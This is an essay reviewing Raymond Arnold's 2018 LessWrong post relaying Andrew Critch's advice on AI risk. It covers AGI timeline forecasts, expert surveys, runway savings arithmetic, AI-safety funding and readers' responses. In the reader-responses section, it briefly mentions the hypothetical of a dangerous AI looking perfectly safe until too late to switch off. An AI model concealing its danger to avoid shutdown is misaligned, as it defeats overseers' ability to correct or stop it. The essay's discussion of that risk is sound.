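# "Taking AI Risk Seriously" (2018): Andrew Critch's advice on AI risk, as reported by Raymond Arnold

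## Why did "Taking AI Risk Seriously" say AGI might come within ten or twenty years, and how has that held up?

In January 2018 Raymond Arnold posted *"Taking AI Risk Seriously" (thoughts by Critch)* on the discussion site LessWrong. The post combined his own reasons for thinking that artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can) might arrive soon with advice he had heard from the researcher Andrew Critch. Arnold wrote it for people who already accepted that AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He wanted them to act on that belief by saving money, making time to think and becoming useful, rather than mainly by donating.

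Much of the argument depends on AI timelines, which are people's estimates of when AGI will arrive. In 2016 Arnold would have guessed that it was "anywhere from 25-100 years" away. By the time he wrote the post, he thought ten years (2028) was "plausible", twenty (2038) "quite possible" and thirty (2048) "quite likely". He gave no percentages. He also thought that whatever other people had estimated two years earlier, their estimates should probably now be shorter and more explicit.

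### What moved him

Most of the evidence came from games. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, had built a system that learned to play Atari video games from only the pixels on the screen. In March 2016 its Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, sooner than most people had expected. AlphaGo Zero, which followed in late 2017, learned Go by playing against itself, without studying human games, and was stronger than AlphaGo.

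Arnold also gave other supporting reasons. Companies were designing chips specifically for AI, which might let brute force substitute for better algorithms. Once a system got near human level at a task, it tended to become superhuman within months, even without any AI improving itself. Laboratories also do not publish everything, so the public record probably lagged behind the state of the art. But he thought neural networks were "probably still a few insights away" from AGI.

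AlphaGo Zero carried the most weight because, as Arnold understood it, its gains came from simplifying the design. AGI would be a long way off if each advance needed more human ingenuity than the last, but if engineers can get a stronger system by removing parts, there may be less left to invent than expected. He presented this as a concrete sign, though not an overwhelming one, that progress could be faster, simpler and more surprising than people assumed.

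Progress in Go is a reasonable thing to update on, but Go is far from AGI. It has fixed rules, a clear winner and unlimited free practice, and most work that people do has none of these. The point about jumping past human level in months also leaves out the decades when Go programs played badly. Secrecy is an even weaker reason to update. Companies kept secrets in 2016 too, so anyone who had allowed for that then had no reason to count it again in 2018 unless the amount of hidden work had grown.

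### Why not wait for the experts to agree?

Arnold's reading list included *There is No Fire Alarm for AGI*, a 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk. Yudkowsky starts with an experiment in which a room slowly fills with smoke. Students who were alone in the room reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who feigned indifference reported it only 10% of the time. He argues that people respond more to a fire alarm than to smoke under a door, even though the smoke is better evidence of fire, mostly because everyone knows that everyone else has heard the alarm, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

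Yudkowsky argues that signs of approaching AGI will always be open to dispute, because people can say of any milestone that the task turned out to be easier than it looked. The people closest to a technology don't reliably see it coming either. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one. At a conference where eminent researchers agreed that AGI was very far away, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers.

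If this is right, anyone who waits for the experts to agree will act too late. That removes a reason for complacency, but Yudkowsky says explicitly that the essay doesn't support any particular date, so it doesn't make the ten-year figure more or less likely. People also said flight was fifty years away when it really was fifty years away.

Arnold used the expert surveys in a similar way. Katja Grace and colleagues had asked 352 researchers, all presenters at leading machine-learning conferences, when machines would overtake human workers, and had varied the wording of the question. AI Impacts, the group that runs the surveys, defines "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It defines "full automation of labor" as the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply.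 Anything that meets the first definition seems to meet the second. Yet researchers asked about high-level machine intelligence gave it even odds of arriving within 44 years, while those asked about full automation of labor gave it even odds within 121 years.

Arnold concluded that professionals who say "at least decades away" have no real model behind the number. Part of the 77-year gap may come from the order of the questions. The second group first put dates on four particular jobs, then on a job they expected machines to master especially late, and only then on all jobs, so each answer may have pushed the next one later. Even so, a gap that large is hard to reconcile with careful forecasting. Arnold didn't stress that if the experts have no model, their "decades" is only weak evidence that AGI will come late, and no evidence that it will come early.

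Surveys of AI researchers haven't improved much as a forecasting tool. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. They gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date was 13 years earlier than in the group's 2022 survey. The other wording still produced a median more than 69 years later, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods. A newer round in December 2024 reached over a thousand researchers. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that the median respondent in that round did not expect AI to solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize class until about 2054. Todd adds that AI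 seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

(The 2047 median, as it happens, lands within a year of Arnold's "quite likely".)

### The objections

Arnold thought the best case against his view came from Sarah Constantin, who had reviewed AI's performance trends in January 2017. Constantin argued that even a system able to master arbitrary arcade games showed no sign of understanding concepts or thinking deliberately about them, so a key piece of general intelligence was missing. Constantin also found that progress was mostly steady. According to the review's summary, as quoted by a commenter on a later essay, deep learning had brought sudden jumps in image and speech recognition but not in strategy games or natural language processing, and it was unclear whether it had done so in translation and arcade games.

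Two of the three milestones on Arnold's list were in a strategy game, the kind of task where Constantin saw no break in the trend. Arnold replied that AlphaGo Zero had appeared after the review, and that even a slower path implied radical change starting in a couple of decades, sooner than he could expect to recover from mistakes. His second point is sound, but it supports a timeline of twenty or thirty years rather than ten.

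A commenter on the post disputed the claim that everyone's estimate should have shortened since 2016. The commenter argued that the Atari and AlphaGo results dated from 2015 and early 2016, so anyone paying attention had already taken them into account. Since then the commenter had seen mainly incremental progress, except for Google's neural translation system of November 2016, and nothing to rule out a temporary boom that would fade once researchers had made the easy advances. The commenter allowed that AI might speed up science and therefore its own development, but this felt more like a plausible story than evidence. Arnold replied that he should probably weaken the claim somewhat, that "three years" would have been a better frame than "two", and that he had been "overfixated on AlphaGo". Rereading Constantin had made him slightly less alarmed.

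Another commenter accepted a 10–20% chance of AGI within a couple of decades, because progress might be unexpectedly fast and nobody knows what AGI requires. But the commenter objected that the post gave the impression that recent advances made AGI highly probable within a few decades. Many experts would reject that, and the post had not argued for it. This seems to me the fairest of the criticisms.

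Arnold largely agreed that the post should not circulate as a public document, because he had written it for people who were already mostly convinced.

The most detailed case against short timelines came late that year, in Baumann's *Thoughts on short timelines* (2018). It disputed the claim that AGI had a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, and put the chance at no more than 1–2%. Baumann reasoned that if AGI were that close, ground-breaking results should be appearing all the time, but there had been nothing comparable since AlphaGo's match in March 2016. Baumann also doubted that progress would suddenly accelerate, because AI could hardly speed up research before it was itself highly intelligent, technologies that already attract heavy investment usually improve smoothly (the top speed of cars, for instance), and more money does little good if talented researchers are the bottleneck.

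Baumann also objected to assigning AGI a 10% chance out of ignorance. Baumann argued that anyone who does this should do the same for advanced nanotechnology, a nuclear catastrophe and a collapse of the financial system, and will soon be nearly certain that something extraordinary will happen within the decade. With twenty independent possibilities at 10% each, the chance of at least one is 88%, and extraordinary events have historically been rarer than that. This shows that ignorance can't justify 10% for everything, but not that AGI is one of the unlikely possibilities. For that, Baumann relied on the observed rate of progress.

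In the comments about this timeline, one person cited OpenAI's analysis that computing use was doubling every 3.5 months. Another gave at least a 20% chance of AGI by 2030, and predicted that within a decade AI would do high-school mathematics and write news text that readers could not tell from a journalist's. Seven months later, the same commenter had changed their estimate to "at least 30 years away", partly because they thought the world did not look the way it would if AGI were near.

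### Borrowed confidence

Arnold admitted that a "somewhat embarrassing chunk" of his ten-to-twenty-year figure came from what smart people he respected seemed to think. He saw a decent chance that those people were in a runaway information cascade, in which people adopt a belief because others hold it, so their agreement is no longer independent evidence.

A small example shows how easily this happens. Suppose the answer to some question is yes or no, and each person has private evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. People answer aloud, in turn, and toss a coin when the considerations balance. The first person goes by private evidence and is wrong with probability 0.3. The second is then also wrong in two cases: their own evidence misleads them too (0.3), or it is correct (0.7), leaves them torn between it and the first answer, and the coin lands badly (0.5). So both are wrong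 with probability

0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195,

or 19.5%. The third person now hears two matching answers, which together outweigh one piece of private evidence, and goes along with them whatever that evidence is. So does everyone after. If the first two disagree, their answers cancel and the process starts afresh with the third person, which brings the chance that a long queue ends up unanimously wrong to about 25%. Eleven people who wrote down their private evidence first and then took a majority vote would be wrong about 8% of the time.

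Each person in the queue is acting reasonably, and the crowd is right three times in four, but the opinions of a hundred people who agree may contain little more information than those of the first two. Real friends do better because they can share their reasons as well as their conclusions, and Arnold did list his reasons. Baumann had a separate worry about the same circle, that people who expect AGI soon are the most likely to spend years thinking about it. The apparent experts would then lean towards early dates even if none of them copied each other.

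### From a date to a plan

Arnold thought that if AGI within ten years is plausible, that possibility should already be changing people's decisions in specific ways. One commenter asked whether he would have told a farmer in the 1700s to stop working, learn engineering and think about what the industrial revolution would look like. The commenter suggested that "wait and see" is also a good strategy.

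Waiting surely made sense for the farmer. Industrialisation took generations, the farmer could watch what the neighbours did, and one farmer's foresight would not have changed its course. Someone who only wants to avoid being caught out by AI is in a fairly similar position. Todd finds no large effects on employment or GDP as of October 2026, so a person who read the post in 2018 and waited has so far lost little by doing so.

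The comparison doesn't apply to people who hoped to influence the outcome. An organiser who was recruiting in the post's comments estimated that the whole field of AI safety had about 50 researchers, and one more person matters in a field that size. Research also takes years to learn, so waiting for a clear signal is risky if Yudkowsky is right that none will come. Even a 10% chance of AGI in ten years is enough to justify a good deal of preparation, if the preparation would help.

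A 10% chance of AGI within ten years isn't enough to justify planning for the early date alone, because a project that takes ten years to produce results would still have a 90% chance of being in time. This point is central to a debate that was still going on in 2026, over whether to concentrate on short timelines or spread plans over a broad range of dates. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates how probable a scenario is from how much good a person could do if it came true, two questions that are often confused in the debate. The usual case for concentrating on early scenarios is that fewer people have prepared for them and that the risk of AI taking over is higher in them. But later scenarios leave time for money, people and understanding to accumulate.

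Forethought compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 and 2045. Its two estimators judge that, if AI doesn't take over, the future is worth roughly 30–50% more in the 2035 world than in the 2027 one. A person should therefore focus on the 2027 world only if they could reduce the risk of takeover by that much more there than in the 2035 world. Forethought thinks experienced people who can start work immediately may well meet this condition, while funders should focus on worlds nearer to 2035, and people trying to improve the long-run future in other ways should focus on later ones still. Forethought concedes that making the estimates on a different day could have reversed the ranking. But this way of setting priorities is useful, and it is missing from Arnold's post, where a shorter timeline means more urgency for everybody.

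### The forecasts in December 2026

The speed of progress since then has supported Arnold's view. Todd compared forecasts with what had happened over the previous 18 months and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress, superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events) most of all. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly overestimated it, and only slightly. Todd's own forecast, which was higher than most, was that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

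AI systems have also become broader, but mostly not through game-playing, which Arnold considered the domain most relevant to AGI. The systems that broke through first learned from enormous amounts of human text, an area where Constantin had found no jump. Learning by trial and reward, the method behind the Atari and Go results, was used later in their training. So Arnold was right about the direction but only partly right about the cause. Constantin thought AI was missing the ability to do "thinking deliberately about concepts", but it is hard to say what that could mean if machines can solve hundreds of open mathematical problems without it. Constantin was describing the systems of 2017, and Arnold had also said that a few insights were lacking, but those insights were found sooner than Constantin's objection suggested.

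Baumann argued that if AGI were near, we should expect ground-breaking results all the time. This was a good test, and although it counted against short timelines in 2018, it supports them in 2026. Baumann also claimed that AI could not speed up research until it was highly intelligent. That claim now supports short timelines too, since Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, describes AI already speeding up research, with a runaway loop as a possible result. However, Baumann preferred to define AGI as machines contributing at least half of the world economy, and nothing close to that has happened.

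It is too early to say whether AGI will arrive on Arnold's early schedule, since the ten-year mark is January 2028, a little under fourteen months away. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed a panel of specialists in April and May 2026. It asked about a high standard, a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' is 2047. These answers predate the autumn's results in mathematics, and the panel's near-term forecasts already looked too low while the survey was open: the median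 expert expected AI to manage 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of the year, and a model reached 3.1 hours in May.

In July, Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told one of the field's main conferences that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. By November, Croxton was reporting that some experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. These positions are technically compatible, since a laboratory could build AGI well before the economy absorbed it. But with experts still disagreeing this much, Yudkowsky's prediction that there would be no clear warning looks better than most forecasts from 2017.

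If January 2028 passes without AGI, that will be only weak evidence against Arnold's claim that ten years was plausible, because plausible things often fail to happen. It would favour Baumann's estimate of 1–2% over an estimate of 10% within the decade by a factor of only about 1.1, whereas AGI arriving in time would favour the 10% estimate by a factor of five to ten.

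## What did Critch advise people to do, and is the advice sound?

Arnold had asked Andrew Critch what advice he would give to people who wanted to donate to AI safety. Critch had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), helped run Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and founded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. As Arnold recalled in *"Taking AI Risk Seriously" (thoughts by Critch)*, Critch instead advised anyone with three years of runway (enough savings to live that long without a salary) to leave their job, learn full-time about the state of AI, decide how they could help, and then start doing it.

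Arnold found this a little extreme, and his caveats soften it considerably. Three years of savings meant enough to live on comfortably, not just enough to get by. People didn't have to stay out of work that long. The studying might take from six months to about two years, and the rest of the money was meant to keep them from being distracted by worries about running out. The advice was for people who could already direct their own study towards a vague goal and who weren't in the middle of plans that seemed comparably important. The milder underlying idea was that improving one's ability to think, learn and act matters more than donating one's last spare dollar.

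Some readers took the advice as a call to become AI safety researchers. One objected that setting aside three years for research sounded "pretty desperate and suboptimal", when the real task was to convince powerful people. Arnold blamed his own wording and clarified that he wanted people to understand the situation well enough to choose a role. Someone who hopes to persuade politicians has to know the subject, and even someone who wants an ordinary job at a useful organisation has to be able to tell which organisations are useful.

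### Why quit rather than donate?

Critch's main reason was that he had nobody to delegate to. He thought large efforts need hierarchies, in which people work on specific problems and report to others who watch the bigger picture. The AI risk hierarchy could only be a couple of layers deep, because few people were competent and understood both the technical side and how organisations deal with each other. He had more projects due in the next six months than he had time for, and no one else with the skills, credentials and contacts to take them on.

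There is other evidence of a shortage. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours talked to leaders in the field for *How to pursue a career in research to lower the risks* (2015), and found that some organisations had more trouble finding researchers they wanted to hire than raising money. But it's less clear that private study would fill the gap Critch described. People can learn the theory and follow the technology from home, but they mostly learn organisational politics inside organisations, and they earn trust by doing earlier assignments well. A year of reading might prepare someone for a junior job, but it wouldn't prepare them to be the deputy Critch needed.

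Critch also believed that long, uninterrupted thinking has increasing returns. Four hours on a problem is qualitatively different from scattered half hours, and a full week is different again. Having a day job or worrying about money makes this hard. He offered no evidence beyond his own experience, though most people who have tried to write anything long will recognise what he describes.

Critch thought major donors should fund people to do this, but that each donor could do so only a few times. It is hard to judge who deserves the money, and once word gets out, people will come for it whether or not they are any good. People who fund themselves avoid this problem, and even if they never help anyone, they benefit from understanding changes that may upend their own lives.

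The personal benefit is the weakest part of the argument. When a reader asked what it would be, Arnold suggested, with very low confidence, skills such as programming, shares in the right companies, and being psychologically ready for a different world. Buying shares doesn't require leaving work for a year. The case for quitting rests on the hope of being useful to others.

### How to study and plan

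Most of Critch's methods also work for people who keep their jobs. He spent progressively longer blocks of time deciding how to spend even longer ones. He might spend half an hour deciding whether a problem was worth four hours. Arnold turned this into a series of steps, starting with three hours of thinking about any complex problem, then three hours about AI, then a whole weekend, and only then rearranging one's life. This may be the best advice in the post, because testing it takes so little time. Someone who is no less confused after a weekend of thinking has learned that they probably shouldn't resign.

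Critch suggested reading the latest publications from DeepMind and OpenAI, and learning whatever background a person needs to follow them. That meant statistics for anyone who can't feel the difference between 0.1% and 1%, calculus for most technical work, and multivariable calculus and linear algebra for machine learning. A commenter doubted that a statistics course would give anyone a gut sense of probabilities, and thought playing with data would work better. People can skip the mathematics and rely on technical friends who predict well, but Critch thought this would limit the plans they could make. Arnold thought of himself as non-technical for ten years before he started learning calculus, which he enjoyed.

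Critch also recommended writing plans in a shared document and showing them to two to four people who think in different ways. If they all agree that the plan makes sense, that is some evidence that it does. Writing exposes assumptions that a person can't hold in mind all at once, and finding reviewers is practice for the harder job of getting people to help. He advised against starting with the most prominent person at each organisation, who will be the busiest. It would probably be better to give each reviewer a separate copy, because reviewers who share a document may agree only because they were influenced by earlier comments.

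Finally, he advised spending money to save time, on things like cabs, food delivery, a larger monitor, a personal trainer or an assistant. He admitted that it took him a lot of practice to get value out of assistants. This spending makes it harder to save for three years of freedom, and how much harder depends on arithmetic that the post leaves out.

### How long does the saving take?

Suppose a person saves a share *s* of their take-home pay and spends the rest, and ignore interest and donations. Each year they put away *s*, and a year without work will cost them 1 − *s*. So *R* years of runway takes

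R(1 − s)/s years

to build. This is a rough calculation of our own, not Critch's or Arnold's, and it gives these results:

| Share of take-home pay saved | Time to save one year of runway | Time to save three years of runway |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 years | 27 years |
| 20% | 4 years | 12 years |
| 40% | 1.5 years | 4.5 years |
| 50% | 1 year | 3 years |

Spending more makes a runway take longer to save, because it leaves less to save and makes each month of runway cost more. If someone who saves 40% of their pay spends another 5% on cabs and takeaways, they need 5.6 years instead of 4.5 to save three years of runway. The extra spending is worthwhile only if the time it saves them is worth a delay of more than a year.

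People who started from nothing in January 2018 and saved 40% of their income could have quit in mid-2022 and finished studying by 2024, well inside the ten years Arnold thought plausible. Those who saved 10% would quit in 2045. Critch did say "if you have three years of runway", so he wasn't telling anyone to spend decades saving. But the time needed to save that much means his advice was mainly for people who already had money or earned far more than they spent.

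### "Earning to Save"

Arnold tried to make the idea work for everyone in *Earning to Save (Give 1%, Save 10%)* (November 2018), a post for the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Many of them pledge to give away 10% of their income. Arnold proposed that newcomers instead give about 1% of what was left after rent and other major expenses, save at least 10% of their net income, and build up enough savings to live comfortably for 12–36 months. He still considered giving 10% a good long-term aim for people who weren't planning to change careers.

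At the recommended savings rate of 10%, the recommended runway takes too long to build. A 25-year-old who starts with no savings will be 34 before they have 12 months of runway, and 52 before they have 36. To have a year's runway within two years, a person has to save a third of their pay. Arnold admitted in the comments that he hadn't worked out the figures rigorously and had mostly moved the customary 10% from donations to savings.

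Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours had already argued in *Why even our readers should save enough to live for 6-24 months* (2015) that people without enough runway should cut back their donations until they had it. The main disagreement was over what counts as runway. Todd's example is Stephanie, a software engineer who has $8,000 saved and lives on $2,000 a month. That gives her four months' runway, or eight if she is willing to rent out her room, move in with her partner and give up restaurants and the gym. She wants 18 months' runway so that she can try founding a company. She could reach that by saving an extra $500 a month for 20 months if she counts on the frugal budget, or for 56 months if she counts on her present standard of living.

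Arnold thought the comfortable version was worth waiting for. He had once quit a job with about six months' runway, found that he needed 18, and was homeless for a while. Renting out rooms to survive took up a lot of his attention, and living with his parents cut him off from people who might have brought him ideas and opportunities. This is one person's bad luck, but Todd noted that the average spell of unemployment in the United States in July 2015 was over seven months, so six months' runway doesn't look ample even without a career change.

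Several readers thought the proposal would make the movement less generous. One pointed out that the average American gives about 2% of their income, so a movement known for giving would be asking its newcomers for less than that. The same reader added that outsiders might doubt the "give later" part would ever happen. Another had given about 8% of a £20,000 annual income in London by living in a tiny room.

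A third commenter drew up a budget for New York. A salary of $55,000 left about $2,970 a month after tax and basic health insurance. Rent and utilities took $1,130, transport $120 and everything else $800, which left $920 to save and donate. The commenter mainly objected to the idea that people who earn more than the local median household, in one of the richest societies on Earth, can't afford to be generous. Arnold replied that he had found it fairly hard to live on $46,000, and that a default has to suit people who earn $26,000 or have student debt. Someone else had felt pressure to give 10% while earning $10,000 in an expensive city, and had done so.

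On the New York budget, someone who saves the whole $920 has a year's runway in a little over two years, while someone who gives half of it away needs four and a half. That is a good reason to postpone giving, provided they do eventually give. One commenter had found a way to make sure of this, by setting aside 10% for charity in a spreadsheet but leaving the money in the bank as part of their runway. Once the charity money and their other savings together covered six months, they could donate the charity money. This seems better than Arnold's 1%, because the spreadsheet shows how much they have promised to give.

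Years later, Arnold still stood by the general argument but not his figures. He was sure that six months was too little for most people, but unsure whether the right number was 12 or 36.

### Studying alone

Arnold also reposted the original piece on the Effective Altruism Forum that November, where a commenter objected to what looked like its model for the whole field, in which people save up, study hard in isolation, do some research, post it, and then get noticed. The commenter argued that this selects for the wrong things and would lose talented people who would have to give up a lot to build savings, who get depressed working alone, or who at first care more about interesting problems than about the end of the world. People in physics and machine learning don't train this way. Many of the field's important ideas weren't written down, so someone who talked to nobody would miss them. And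 under the plan, individuals take the risk while others get most of the benefit, which makes the community less likely to do anything to reduce that risk.

Arnold answered that the advice was for some people at the margin, especially those who were planning just to donate, and wasn't a plan for growing the field. The time off was for people to learn about the problem, not to write papers on their own. He agreed that having mentors and companions was better, but there weren't enough mentors, so it was necessary to select people who could work things out for themselves. Critch wanted people who could run new projects without constant checking, and having more of them would make room for those who needed guidance.

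This reply is fair about selection, but it doesn't address the point about risk. If the field gains from people spending their savings, it could share the cost. The commenter was also right about unwritten ideas. Arnold wrote the post partly because people who thought seriously about these things tended to share their ideas only in private, with people they trusted.

The plan doesn't require isolation, though. A software developer in the Bible Belt who knew nobody who would take AI risk seriously asked on LessWrong when it would be reasonable to contact people in the field. Matthew Graves, who handled much of MIRI's recruiting, told them to write too early rather than too late, since at worst they would get a stock email with useful links. Graves also advised finding an interesting open problem and then learning the tools for solving it, instead of working through every reading list first.

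Critch gave future researchers less solitary advice. In *Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers* (2018), he told them to get into a good graduate school, concentrate on learning what they personally needed to understand, and not worry about contributing until they were ready. He feared that pressure to contribute early would lead people to pretend that irrelevant work was relevant to safety. A commenter replied that people who only absorb knowledge get no practice at producing it, and had seen people who were excellent at studying get completely lost when they had to find a new problem. Graves's approach of starting from a problem avoids this lack of practice, as does the suggestion in *AGI safety career advice* that people without mentors, who only occasionally do great work, should choose research that gives them quick feedback.

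Readers also disagreed about whether groups could help people who don't get started alone. One commenter proposed small groups that would meet for half an hour a week to report progress and set goals. Arnold was sceptical. In his experience, gym partnerships soon collapse once one partner misses a session. He thought the field desperately needed people who could start by themselves, and that a mentor who takes on someone who can't gains an obligation instead of an ally. The commenter agreed that self-starting was necessary, but thought that nobody stays motivated indefinitely when faced with a lot of unfamiliar mathematics, and that some people who fall just short would manage with a little structure. An organiser of the AI Safety Camp, which planned several months of online group research followed by two weeks together in Gran Canaria, went further, arguing that a new field attracts people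 who tolerate risk, and that those people shouldn't expect everyone else to join in the same way.

Large organised programmes have since become a normal way to start working on AI risk. MATS, which pairs newcomers with research mentors, reports that 75% of those who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. This shows that capable people needn't start alone, but it doesn't settle the argument, because MATS is selective and probably picks people who would have started anyway.

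### Who pays now?

Someone who wants to make the change in 2026 has options that Critch's listeners lacked. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* pays for independent study and career exploration as well as degrees. BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* support people who move into AI safety or biosecurity full-time. MATS, Pivotal Research in London, Anthropic, OpenAI and others offer fellowships with mentors.

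| Funder | Money | Length | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact | $20,000–$200,000 | Agreed case by case | Evidence of recent action; full-time work; weekly updates |
| Coefficient Giving | Applicant proposes a budget | Examples of exploration run from three months to a year | A reasoned account of how it leads to a useful career |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | $5,000 a month, plus housing and meals | Ten weeks | Research with a mentor |
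| Pivotal Research, early 2026 | £6,000–£8,000 in total | Nine weeks | Research with a mentor, in London |
| Anthropic | $3,850 a week | Four months | Permission to work in the US, UK or Canada |
| OpenAI, from September 2026 | Monthly stipend | Just under five months | A substantial output, such as a paper or dataset |

The BlueDot grant is the closest to what Critch had in mind, since applicants don't need to know yet how they will contribute, though they do need a serious hypothesis and a way to test it. BlueDot has made 84 of these grants, totaling $5.3 million, for an average of about $63,000. That would cover two and a half years of the New Yorker's living costs at 2018 prices, before any tax or health insurance. So Critch's claim that a major donor could afford to fund people this way only a few times no longer holds.

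His worry about judging applicants has held up better. BlueDot addresses it by asking for work samples, sometimes interviewing people or contacting references, and checking on them every week. This favours people who have already begun, and those with nothing to show must still start on their own time or money. They can try for something smaller first. BlueDot Impact's *Grants* include rapid awards of up to $20,000, and it has made 1,359 of these, averaging about $3,200. Mentors are also still in demand. The largest MATS programme so far, in summer 2026, needed 100 mentors for 120 fellows.

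Savings are still useful for other reasons. They cover the weeks before a funder decides and the months of job-hunting after a grant ends. BlueDot can't send money to India or China, among other countries, and none of these programmes is meant for someone who only wants to understand what is coming. Savings also let people pursue ideas that funders dislike. But as a commenter on "Earning to Save" pointed out, a grant usually means that experienced people have looked at a project and thought it worth doing, and self-funders have to find that scrutiny themselves.

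The biggest change is in how long it makes sense to prepare. Todd noted in 2015 that runway matters less to people who think it's especially important to make a difference now. According to *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice* (2026), some leading researchers see a 60% chance that AI will begin automating AI research by the end of 2028. A person who starts from nothing today would have to save about a third of their pay to have one year's runway by then, and almost 60% to have three. Anyone who takes that forecast seriously and doesn't already have the money should probably reverse Critch's order by doing some work in the evenings, showing it to people, applying for a grant, and quitting their job when somebody agrees to pay them.

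## How did readers respond, and what part did the post play in 2018?

LessWrong readers gave *"Taking AI Risk Seriously" (thoughts by Critch)* 110 points and 68 comments, a good but not exceptional response there. Of the 30 posts in the site's archive for 25–31 January 2018, three scored higher and two had more comments. The top two were a post-mortem of the website Arbital, with 231 points, and Scott Alexander's post on LessWrong and cryptocurrency, with 224. When Arnold reposted his piece on the Effective Altruism Forum in November, it got 26 points and nine comments.

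A dozen later posts and comments link to "Taking AI Risk Seriously". One is Baumann's case against short timelines. The latest is from February 2021, so a modest number of people evidently found the post worth citing for some years.

### What readers said they would do

One commenter, a software developer from the Bible Belt, had a computer engineering degree and several years of work experience, and had already spent a couple of weeks planning how to catch up on AI. They studied for fun and weren't afraid of the mathematics, but they feared losing years to the reading lists and having to spend time getting noticed instead of learning. Another commenter had timelines about as short as Arnold's and was already trying to take them more seriously. Both had started without Arnold's post, though it may have encouraged them.

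One reader wrote that, "in part due to this post", they would spend at least 40 hours that summer thinking about AI timelines in enough detail to base life decisions on the result. They promised to confirm publicly by 15 August whether they had done it. There seems to be no trace of that confirmation, and nobody in the thread followed up. The reader may have done the thinking without mentioning it.

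Some readers had more basic questions. One asked why Arnold hadn't included "AI will be dangerous" among the claims he set out, and couldn't tell whether he wanted people to think about the technical problem or about their own plans. Another didn't see why people wouldn't simply switch off an AI that was becoming dangerous. The answers were that it might look perfectly safe until it was too late, and that people are bad at giving up useful things because of a risk. Arnold replied that the post wasn't aimed at people who still had these doubts.

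A LessWrong regular added that perhaps 40% of the site's content already dealt with these questions, and that they didn't want to repeat the same debates with every newcomer. The first reader replied that they weren't asking for a repeat, but that there should be new arguments by now. The complaint was fair, since Arnold's point was that the last two years had changed the situation.

### Guilt and social pressure

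One commenter thought everything in the post was obvious and that most LessWrong readers could have worked it out themselves. The commenter argued that people fail to act because they can't take certain beliefs seriously without a lot of difficult work on their own minds, so posts full of facts mostly reach people who already agree. At best, such posts get some readers to act out of social pressure or scrupulosity (an anxious, excessive sense of duty), which the commenter called "pretty useless". Yet the same commenter told everyone to share the post until all their acquaintances were sick of it, which seems to be a form of social pressure.

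Another commenter wrote that there was already "a cadre of depressed rationalists in Berkeley" (members of the community that grew up around LessWrong) trying to do roughly what Critch advised. Their friends admired people who worked on AI risk, so they built their self-image around working on it, and anything that felt like a failure hurt both their mood and their work. The commenter compared them to graduate students, who burn out when everyone they know judges people by their research. It's hard for a whole group to stop caring about this at the same time. The commenter advised studying AI on one's own, preferably far away from the others, and keeping up with their work but finding friends elsewhere.

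The commenter didn't say how many people were in this condition, and studying far from everyone has the drawbacks other readers pointed out. But people can keep their friends separate from their colleagues without moving. Someone with a mentor and several reviewers can still spend weekends with people who don't care how the research is going.

Arnold had once responded to the thought that the world was burning by becoming more and more miserable for three years, and he had seen others do the same. He put a warning for scrupulous readers at the top of the post and wrote that he didn't see any of this as an obligation. It had taken him five years to become able to consider the subject seriously, and for the first couple of those years he had needed to think about it without pressure. He ended by calling the next ten or twenty years "a marathon, not a sprint". He thought people should try to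 get as much done as they could over that whole period rather than exhaust themselves in six months. He added that unsustainable effort might be called for at some point, but not yet.

The rest of the post is more urgent. Critch, in Arnold's paraphrase, thought there might be only ten years left and that every opportunity to turn money into time was valuable. Arnold suggested that people who think the world may be ending should perhaps do things that feel extreme. Readers prone to guilt will probably remember those lines better than the one about the marathon, and Arnold gave them no way to tell whether they were working too hard.

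Arnold answered the charge that such posts work only through guilt. He said his conversations with Critch had led him to actually take AI risk seriously, which he found valuable and which had nothing to do with scrupulosity or social pressure. This depended on his state of mind that year, and at least partly on talking to a serious person who worked on the problem. He would consider the time well spent if a couple of readers in the right circumstances got a quarter of the same benefit.

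That is a modest aim, and the 40-hour reader's case suggests Arnold may have achieved it. But Arnold's own story also supports part of the objection. Anyone could read about AlphaGo Zero in 2017, and he had known the arguments for years, but he still needed hours of conversation with someone he trusted before he acted on them.

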